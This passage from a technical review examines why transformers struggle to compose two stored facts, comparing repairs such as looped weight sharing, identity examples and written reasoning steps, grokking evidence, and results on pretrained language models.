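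Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their small graph, where all 20 relations can occur in either hop. They again left out all two-hop training queries, and the model got every two-hop test query wrong, whether the facts were ID or OOD. They describe this as an adaptation rather than a replication, since the data differ in several ways. The experiment also doesn't show whether identity examples would help a model that trains on II queries and could learn the second lookup from them.

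Stronger regularization made the identity examples more effective on the harder versions of the simplified task. With higher weight decay or smaller starting weights, OOD accuracy recovered substantially, and the hidden states for a first hop such as (Ada, boss) moved closer to those for the word "Ben". With small starting weights, this alignment came before the rise in accuracy. The model may then be doing two real lookups, and the effect of weight decay fits the idea that pressure toward smaller weights also merges the two forms in a looped model.

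### Presenting every fact in a second format

The placeholder format of Venuto and Venuto repairs the second hop in a standard transformer. On their small graph, accuracy on OOD queries rose to 100% after a delay. On the full-size graph, accuracy rose much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. They expect it would reach 100% with more training but lacked the computing power to check.

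This shows that OOD composition doesn't require a looped model. But Venuto and Venuto did not examine their model's internals, so it is unclear whether it stored the OOD facts in its upper layers or answered some other way.

The small graph is also easier because it provides more examples of each pair of relations. It has only 400 possible pairs, so its 47,880 training inferences provide about 120 examples of each. The full graph has 40,000 possible pairs and would provide only about 12 examples of each at the same φ. The model might need the larger number of examples to connect the new format to two-hop queries.

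### Writing out the bridge

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained the same kind of eight-layer model on the same kind of data but made it write down the bridge before answering. Given (Ada, boss, sister), the model first produces "Ben" and then, with "Ben" added to its input, "Cora". At φ = 7.2, it answered nearly all new II queries after about 4,000 steps, while implicit reasoning takes hundreds of thousands. It also learned to answer OO queries, with an accuracy that Zhang and colleagues, citing this work, put at nearly 100%.

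Once the model writes the bridge, it becomes an input token, so the model can use the facts in its lower layers for both hops. Yao and colleagues found a circuit that works this way. When the model produces the bridge, the bridge's identity is readable at layer 3 for ID facts and layer 5 for OOD facts. On the next forward pass, the model retrieves the tail from "sister" and the bridge, "Ben", without using "Ada" or "boss". Even a two-layer transformer could learn the task this way.

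The model still has to transfer facts to a new word order. An atomic fact has the form "Ben, teacher", but the written-out version of a query puts "teacher" before "Ben". Success on OO queries shows that the model can retrieve an OOD fact in this order, even though the fact never appears that way in training. The comparison model did the same when the attribute came before the name.

Yao and colleagues instead attribute the failure of implicit reasoning to pairs of relations in the OOD queries that never occur together in training. But this doesn't follow from their description of the data, which splits individual facts and not relations. If the split is random, as in the original dataset, then at φ = 7.2 each pair of relations appears on average nearly seven times in training, and only about one in a thousand pairs would be missing. That is too few to explain the failure, so the location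 of the facts remains the better explanation.

They also tested how many errors the written steps can contain, this time with a two-layer model. When only the final answers were wrong, error rates below 20% had little effect on the model. Errors in both the bridge and the answer did much more damage, even at 5% and 10%.

Surprisingly, training with fewer two-hop examples made OOD generalization faster, unless the number was very small. In implicit reasoning, by contrast, a higher φ speeds up learning. Yao and colleagues suggest that a larger set takes longer to memorize. A simpler explanation is that the model needs relatively few examples to learn the written format, because each step is a lookup it has already practiced on atomic facts.

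### What each repair costs

The table compares the repairs by their best results on two-hop queries that use OOD facts in both hops, or on the nearest equivalent.

| Repair | What it requires | Best OOD result | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing | A looped architecture | 84% on synthetic data, 66% on Wikidata5M | Late and incomplete generalization, overthinking |
| Input vectors for the upper layers | Separate training of parts of the network | 15% | Poor use of OOD facts as first hops |
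| Identity examples | One extra example per bridge | Nearly 100% with one relation per hop, 0% with 20 | Shortcut that fails with many relations |
| Placeholder format | An extra copy of every atomic fact | 100% on the small graph | Incomplete on the full graph |
| Written steps | The bridge in every two-hop training example | Nearly 100% | The answer is no longer implicit |

The percentages come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. It is easier to compare what the repairs require, particularly whether OOD facts need special treatment. The placeholder format worked fully only when every OOD fact appeared in it. Similarly, each bridge entity needs its own identity example. In a real training corpus, it would be hard to know in advance which facts and entities a model will have to combine, so all of them would need this treatment.

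Weight sharing and written steps don't have this problem, since the OOD facts can stay in their original format. Written steps require training examples that include the right bridge, and the model needs an additional run for every hop when it answers. They don't teach the model to combine facts within a single run, so they avoid the failure of implicit reasoning rather than repair it. A looped model, which shares weights, needs no information about bridges, but it takes longer to train and still gets many OO queries wrong.

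An experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that training with written steps and reusing layers could work together. They took a model trained with written steps and ran its layers twice, with the same weights, on a query with a placeholder where the bridge would normally appear. They report that the final hidden state at the placeholder still gave the right tail, but give no accuracy figure. If the result holds up, a model could learn each hop from written examples and then perform both without writing out the bridge.

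## Whether late generalization and the circuit are the same thing

Grokking is a late rise in accuracy on new queries, whereas the generalizing circuit is the mechanism that reaches the answer through the bridge. Both appeared over the same stretch of training in the original composition model at φ = 7.2, but this does not show that a late rise in accuracy always indicates the circuit. He and colleagues tested in looped transformers whether one implies the other.

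Their data followed the original design, with φ set to 18. During training, they applied the logit lens to the hidden states at every layer as the model processed OOD queries, and counted the bridge as found if any decoded state matched it. They define a model as having the circuit if it reaches its answer through a bridge that is readable in its middle layers.

### The same route with and without the wait

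The first run, called natural grokking, used this data unchanged. The model fitted its training data at about step 100,000. Over roughly the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the right bridge consistently in its middle layers on OOD queries. It was slower to learn to turn these bridges into answers, and accuracy stabilized only after 1 million steps.

The late rise here occurs only on OOD queries. At φ = 18, even a standard transformer answers new II queries before it has fitted its training data.

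In the second run, the researchers added training inferences that pair an OOD fact with an ID fact. For example, the OO query (Eli, boss, teacher) needs the OOD facts (Eli, boss, Ben) and (Ben, teacher, Dev). They would add an OI query such as (Eli, boss, sister) for the first fact and an IO query such as (Ada, boss, teacher) for the second, but keep the OO query out of training. By step 300,000, the bridge was readable whenever the model answered an OO query correctly. The paper does not report how many answers were correct at that point.

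The additions may have been small. If there was one new query per fact and position, at most about 4,000 were added to the 684,000 inferences already in the training data.

He et al. conclude that the route forms early, for ID facts, and that long training gradually connects the remaining facts to it. Their curves don't show the early formation directly, because they track the bridge only on OOD queries. The route also doesn't form early at every ratio. In the standard model at φ = 7.2, the upper layers began to use the bridge only during grokking, even for ID facts, so the late rise did mark the formation of the circuit there.

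### Late accuracy without a readable bridge

The third run added only the queries in which OOD facts are second hops, such as (Ada, boss, teacher). Accuracy again rose late, in a curve that looked like grokking, but the bridge was not readable in the middle layers when the model answered correctly. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking" and conclude that a model can generalize late without forming the circuit.

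This conclusion needs a qualification. The graph is random, so a model can't work out that the answer to (Eli, boss, teacher) is "Dev" without knowing that Eli's boss is Ben. If it gets many such queries right, it must carry enough information about Ben, the bridge, in some form to pick out his teacher. The experiment shows only that the logit lens couldn't read that form in the layers where it could in the other runs.

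The model might use an internal code for Ben that doesn't resemble his name, like the one Ye and colleagues found in a model trained without ID atomic facts. The model might also identify Ben later than the other models do. In either case, if it has the usual causal mask, the state at "boss" must yield "Ben" by the last layer, as it does for the atomic fact (Eli, boss, Ben).

The logit lens can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) recommends the tuned lens, which uses a small translator trained for each layer to make the decoded output match the model's final prediction. It describes the result as substantially less biased. He and colleagues call their method the logit lens but cite the paper that introduced the tuned lens, so it isn't entirely clear which they used.

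In large language models, the order in which entities become readable can also be misleading. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity became readable at the subject. A circuit that works through the hops in order should make the first bridge readable in an earlier layer than the answer.

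Readings and answers do agree in some looped models. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compared accuracy on chains of different lengths with the readability of the entities along 20-hop chains, for one to six loops, and found a similar staircase pattern in both. A readable bridge entity can therefore help show how far a model has got along a chain, but a missing one is much weaker evidence that the model has taken another route.

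Patching gives better evidence. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) used patching on a transformer that applies the same three layers up to 30 times. The researchers copied an entity's state from an early position in a chain to a later one, beyond the hops the model had trained on, and checked whether the next position produced the entity that the later relation gives for the copied entity. The results support the idea that the model reuses the same lookup at different hops, although the researchers didn't remove cases in which the original and altered chains led to the same entity. He and colleagues report no comparable test on the model from their third run.

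A simpler check would be to read out the answer after the first loop. Fu and colleagues did this with their looped transformer and got the right answer for only 8.8% of the two-hop training queries, compared with 100% after the second loop. Their model was therefore not simply storing finished answers in its layers. The same measurement on the third run would show whether its second loop contributes to the answer.

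### A readable bridge without the right answer

There is firmer evidence that a model can find the bridge and still fail to generalize. In the natural run, the bridge was readable on OOD queries long before accuracy stabilized. Zhang and Chen produced a more lasting failure in a looped model that normally passes the bridge's name to the second loop. When they passed the bridge as a hidden state instead, the model still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of OOD questions but answered at most 3% of them correctly. Its accuracy on new ID questions was between 92% and 94%.

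The original version of this model developed a similar gap during its late decline in OOD accuracy. It still found the right bridge for at least 86% of OOD questions in 17 of 18 runs, and giving it the true bridge raised its OOD accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

### New facts after the circuit has formed

A model that has learned the composition rule should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. He and colleagues tested this by training their finished models further on 2,000 new atomic facts, about one per entity. Each new fact gave a known entity a relation it didn't have before. To limit forgetting, they also kept training on 8,000 of the original ID facts and all the two-hop queries those facts support. If the 8,000 were a random sample, they would support about 32,000 queries, or four per retained fact.

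Suppose the model learns that Hana's landlord is Ben. The query (Hana, landlord, sister) then uses the new fact as its first hop and an old one as its second. The model from the natural run often found the right bridge for such queries and then completed the second hop at once. Now suppose it learns that Ben's landlord is Finn. The query (Ada, boss, landlord) needs this fact as its second hop, and the model found Ben but failed to produce Finn.

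Standard transformers show the same asymmetry between OI and IO queries, but this model had overcome it for its original facts. The asymmetry also complicates the explanation of why looping helps. If long training had made the hidden form of Ben fully equivalent to his name, the second loop should have been able to use any new fact about him. The two forms may have become interchangeable only for facts the model already knew. Further training, which included only a fifth of the original atomic facts, may also have made the two forms less equivalent.

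The further training may also have been too short. It lasted 40,000 steps, whereas the natural run took about 900,000 steps after fitting its data before OOD accuracy stabilized. He and colleagues conclude that a new second-hop fact requires either another period of grokking or substantially more training data covering the new facts and their compositions.

The other two models had quite different results on new facts.

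| OOD facts in training inferences | Accuracy on OO queries | Readable bridge | New fact as first hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stable after 1 million steps | Yes | Works at once |
| First and second hops | Reaches the same circuit within 300,000 steps | Yes | Same as the natural run |
| Second hops only | Rises late | No | Fails |

The model from the third run memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones, even though it performed comparably to the other models on the original OOD queries. This result is the best evidence that the model works differently from the others, because the result doesn't depend on reading hidden states. It still fits the idea of an internal code for Ben. If the second lookup responds only to that code, a new fact that produces Ben's name in the ordinary form won't trigger the lookup.

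He and colleagues also plot the results of a control group for the original training, but they don't compare it with the other models in their discussion, so it is hard to judge how much of the quick success on first hops is due to the circuit.

### Whether the wait is worthwhile

He and colleagues conclude that waiting for grokking is worthwhile only when compositional examples are scarce, and that training can otherwise stop once the model has fitted its data. The first two runs support the broad claim, since the extra examples saved at least 700,000 steps and the two models handled new facts equally well. They don't quite show that training can stop as soon as the data is fitted, because the natural run fitted its data at about step 100,000 and the figure given for the second run is 300,000.

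Compositional examples were also scarce for only a few facts. Every run had 18 inferred facts for each ID fact, and only the 5% of facts labelled OOD had none. Where such examples are rare for all facts, longer training may not be enough. In Zhang and Chen's experiments at φ = 2, a plain looped transformer's OOD accuracy never exceeded 1.2%, and doubling the number of two-hop sentences didn't help. Their 3,000 passes may have been too few, since a two-loop model in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* needed about 7,000 at φ = 7.2.

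The advice to wait therefore applies best to a training set that has plenty of compositions overall but lacks them for certain facts. If those facts are known, adding examples of them is more efficient than waiting. *Grokking in the Wild* does this by adding synthetic inferences to facts from Wikipedia. The third run suggests that such additions can raise test accuracy without giving the model a skill that extends to new facts, so accuracy on the original test queries is not enough to judge them. He and colleagues also ran a version that added OOD facts only as first hops, which could help show which position matters, but they draw no conclusion from it.

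There is even less reason to wait for late generalization if the facts keep changing, because the fully grokked model couldn't use a new fact as a second hop without more training.

All these results come from looped transformers, and He and colleagues don't expect them to carry over to standard ones. They also say they couldn't search widely for the kinds of data that produce fake grokking, because the runs took more than a million steps. They don't report how many times they repeated each run. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* criticizes the common practice of reporting grokking from single runs, and its own small models grokked in only some runs under the same settings. The difference between the third run and the other two could therefore be partly due to chance.

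## What carries over to language models trained on text

Nearly all the evidence about the two circuits comes from models that predict the next symbol from a few input symbols. Researchers have checked only parts of the account in language models trained on text. They have measured how often these models fail to combine facts they have learned, searched for the bridge inside a few of them, and taught them invented facts to see which facts the models can chain.

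### How text differs from a synthetic graph

In the synthetic data, an atomic fact always has the same form, with the entity's name directly before the relation. Text states facts in many ways, some of which put the name further away, as in "Ben was late again. His teacher, Dev, had already started." To predict "Dev", the model has to bring information about Ben forward from an earlier sentence, which is a little like the second half of a two-hop query. Venuto and Venuto got a standard model to use OOD facts as second hops by presenting every fact in one extra format, so varied wording might have some of the same effect on a language model. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the failure would be milder in text than in the graph.

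It is also much harder to tell which facts are OOD, since nobody has a list of the inferences in a pretraining corpus. Shortcuts are harder to rule out too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" could easily have appeared together in training, so a model could link them directly. They therefore exclude questions whose head entity and answer might have appeared together.

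The ratio of inferred to atomic facts, φ, is probably lower in real data. *Grokking in the Wild* derives an upper limit on φ for a random graph. The limit is about the number of facts per entity, which is 20 in the usual synthetic graph. Most real collections of facts are far sparser, and the question-answering data in that paper started with about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* says it is unclear whether pretraining data has enough two-hop facts for each atomic one.

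Real names often have several tokens. Using multi-token names delayed generalization in Wang and colleagues' model but did not prevent it. Language models also have many more layers than that model, which leaves more room for a second lookup and perhaps for a second copy of a fact.

The biggest difference is in training. The efficiency argument concerns a model that keeps training long after it has fitted its data. A language model usually sees most of its text only a few times, and it can never predict every token correctly, because the preceding words often don't determine the next one. Zhang and Chen found that such tokens can affect OOD accuracy. In one version of their experiment, they replaced the undetermined tokens with the probabilities that a predictor treating all entities alike would give, and OOD accuracy ended at 58% on average. When they also limited training on two-hop sentences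 to the answer, it ended at 99% or higher in all six runs. They leave open whether sentences that compose facts have the same effect in real corpora.

### The compositionality gap in current models

Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose two facts it can state separately. The gap has not closed. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 open models with written reasoning switched off and gives detailed results on real-world facts for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

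They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, with 200 chains of each length. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To make shortcuts less likely, they dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbors. In the memory test, they counted a chain only if the model had answered correctly when asked about each of its facts separately.

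The three models correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, with an invented name for every entity and 16 decoy chains mixed in, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones.

This difference fits the argument about layers, because attention can read a fact in the prompt at any layer. Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but their small model had trained on the task itself.

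Storage can't be the whole explanation, though, since the models also failed on longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 81% at four hops to 29% at six, and the other two models ended up at chance. Each hop seems to need some layers of its own, wherever the facts are.

The memory scores are close to what random storage would produce, which is about 50% for two facts and, by the same reasoning, about 4% (one in 24) for four. But a model that lost half of its remaining right answers at each extra hop would get 50% at two hops and 12.5% at four, which fits about as well. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because two entities without a direct link in Wikidata can still appear in the same article. The benchmark covers only open models, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in the leading closed ones.

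Pretraining alone seems to teach two-step lookup slowly. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three birth years and three pairs of people born in the same year, and the model had to use one of the pairs to find a person's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The prompt supplied the facts, so the test doesn't measure how models use stored ones. It does suggest that ordinary text gives models of this size little practice in using one lookup to start another.

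### Where the bridge appears in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason inside six open models. They built 82,020 queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. They compared queries the model answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

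The logit lens reads a hidden state as a single token, which doesn't suit multi-token names like "John Lennon". Biran and colleagues instead inserted the state into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. At the last token of "the performer of Imagine", they recovered the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it went on to answer correctly. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first became readable at that token.

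| Model | Layers in the model | Query answered correctly | Query answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The final answer became readable later, at the last token of the query, so the order is the same as in the eight-layer model. Zhang and Chen also cite a 2025 study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, which found that the second hop in a pretrained model relies on its late MLP layers.

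The title's claim that the first hop finishes too late has weaker support. Biran and colleagues write that the bridge generally appears later when the model fails, but this holds for four of the six models, and the delay reaches three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B. In the other two, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures. In many failures, the model found the bridge early enough but didn't use it, which also happens in the small models when the second hop is an OOD fact.

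They also tried to repair the failures with back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer, puts it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there. The state then passes through some of the layers twice, much as it would in a looped transformer. For up to 66% of the failed queries, some choice of layers made the model answer correctly.

A query counts as repaired in that percentage if any pair of layers works, and a model with 80 layers has about 3,000 pairs to choose from, so the percentage is an upper limit on what a fixed rule could achieve. Still, the result suggests that the knowledge for the second hop was often present in layers that the bridge had reached too late or had already passed. The result doesn't establish whether the later layers lacked the fact or had too few layers left to use it.

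### Two invented facts

Teaching a model new facts removes doubt about what it saw in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

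All four models learned the facts. They could also answer two-hop questions about the 243 held-out pairs when they wrote out the steps, though GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss in two of the models, and in both it was almost the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

The held-out questions are OO queries, which the standard small models also fail. The ratio φ was also very low, at 0.5 (450 two-hop facts to 900 atomic facts), while the lowest value in Wang and colleagues' experiments was 3.6. Each bridge belonged to only one chain, so the design had no II queries to test whether the models had learned any composition. The failure agrees with the account, but several other explanations also predict it.

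The researchers suspect that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it trains on Russ's marriage and as an input when it trains on Hay's birthplace, and that the two forms don't match. To try to make them match, they added an objective at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B that pushed the hidden state at the end of "Russ's spouse" toward either the vector for the word "Hay" or a state from which the output layer would produce that word. The model learned this perfectly for the people in the training questions but not for anyone else, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

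It did learn to combine the facts to some extent when both always appeared in the same training document. The researchers suggest that the model can then link Russ directly to the city, a shortcut rather than composition. Llama 3 8B could also answer some two-hop questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts among ten unrelated pairs.

In the most informative exception, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts and tested whether it could combine them with real ones. For example, they taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across 63 kinds of question, the model answered about 20% correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the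 facts it could recall.

These are OI queries, which the small models also learn to answer. A real fact about Scala could have served as a second hop in the pretraining text, in a phrase such as "the language Odersky created". The paper concludes more broadly that a model can compose two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. But its experiment always put the invented fact first, and the account predicts failure in the reverse order.

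### Raising the ratio in question-answering data

*Grokking in the Wild* tests whether a higher ratio makes grokking work on real facts. It uses 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each take several facts from Wikipedia to answer, and adds new facts and questions written by a language model.

| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original atomic and inferred facts | 120 and 60 | 200 and 100 |
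| After augmentation | 1,000 and 8,000 | 800 and 5,000 |
| Inferred facts per atomic fact | 8 | 6.25 |
| Accuracy on new ID questions | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy on OOD questions | 96% | 7% |

The model is an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. A model trained on the original comparison data fitted all its training questions, but its accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions never rose late in training. The paper's GPT-2 baseline scored 59% on OOD comparison and 3% on OOD composition, so the extra data helped comparison a lot but barely helped composition.

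This matches the contrast in the synthetic data. According to the argument about layers, the added questions could help the model compose OOD facts only by using those facts as second hops, and then the facts would no longer be OOD.

The paper's data is further from real text than its title suggests. The main experiments use short triples such as "Paris, country, France" instead of Wikipedia paragraphs. A language model also wrote 880 of the 1,000 comparison facts and 600 of the 800 composition facts. Some of these additions were false, and the paper argues that the false ones can still help because they make the trained model rely on the structure of the relations. It leaves properly measuring their effect on the trained model's factual accuracy to later work. The paper also defines OOD in two ways. One passage defines OOD questions by facts that never appeared in a training inference, as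 in the synthetic data, while another mentions only new combinations of entities and relations.

Apart from this study and the looped models that Zhang and colleagues trained on Wikidata5M, the evidence for grokking on real facts is thin.

### What would count against the account

The claim most open to refutation is that a standard model can use a fact in the second hop only if its training included compositions that use the fact there. Ye and colleagues found this in their small models, even for facts that had appeared in first hops. A counterexample would be a language model that reliably completes second hops with facts that appeared in no composition during training.

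Researchers could test this by reversing the Scala experiment. The model already knows that Martin Odersky created Scala. They could fine-tune it on the invented fact that Scala's mascot is an otter, always using the name "Scala", and then ask it for the mascot of the language that Odersky created. If the account is right, the model should almost never answer correctly without written steps. Even 20% accuracy, which Llama 3 8B reached in the other order, would count against the account.

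The wording of the training sentences would matter. "The mascot of Odersky's language is an otter" is already a composition, and "Its mascot is an otter", in a paragraph about Scala, comes close to one. If the model succeeded only after training on sentences like these, varied text would supply the practice that the synthetic data lacks, and the account would still hold in a weaker form. If it succeeded even when every training sentence used the language's name, the claim about practice would be wrong.

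Such a success could still be consistent with the claim about layers. A large model might store a new fact redundantly in many layers, in which case blocking the late MLPs should remove the two-hop answers but not the single facts. If the model still answered the two-hop questions, the second lookup would not depend on a copy in the late layers.

Augmentation could provide a different kind of counterexample. If adding more inferences about other facts raised a standard model's accuracy on OOD composition well above 7%, practice with the rule would carry over from fact to fact, contrary to the account. Raising φ to 18 had no such effect on the synthetic graph.

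Researchers would learn much less from further failures, because a fine-tuned language model would fail in the same way whether the cause was a low ratio of inferred to atomic facts, short training, a mismatch between the two forms of the bridge entity, or a missing copy of the facts in the upper layers.
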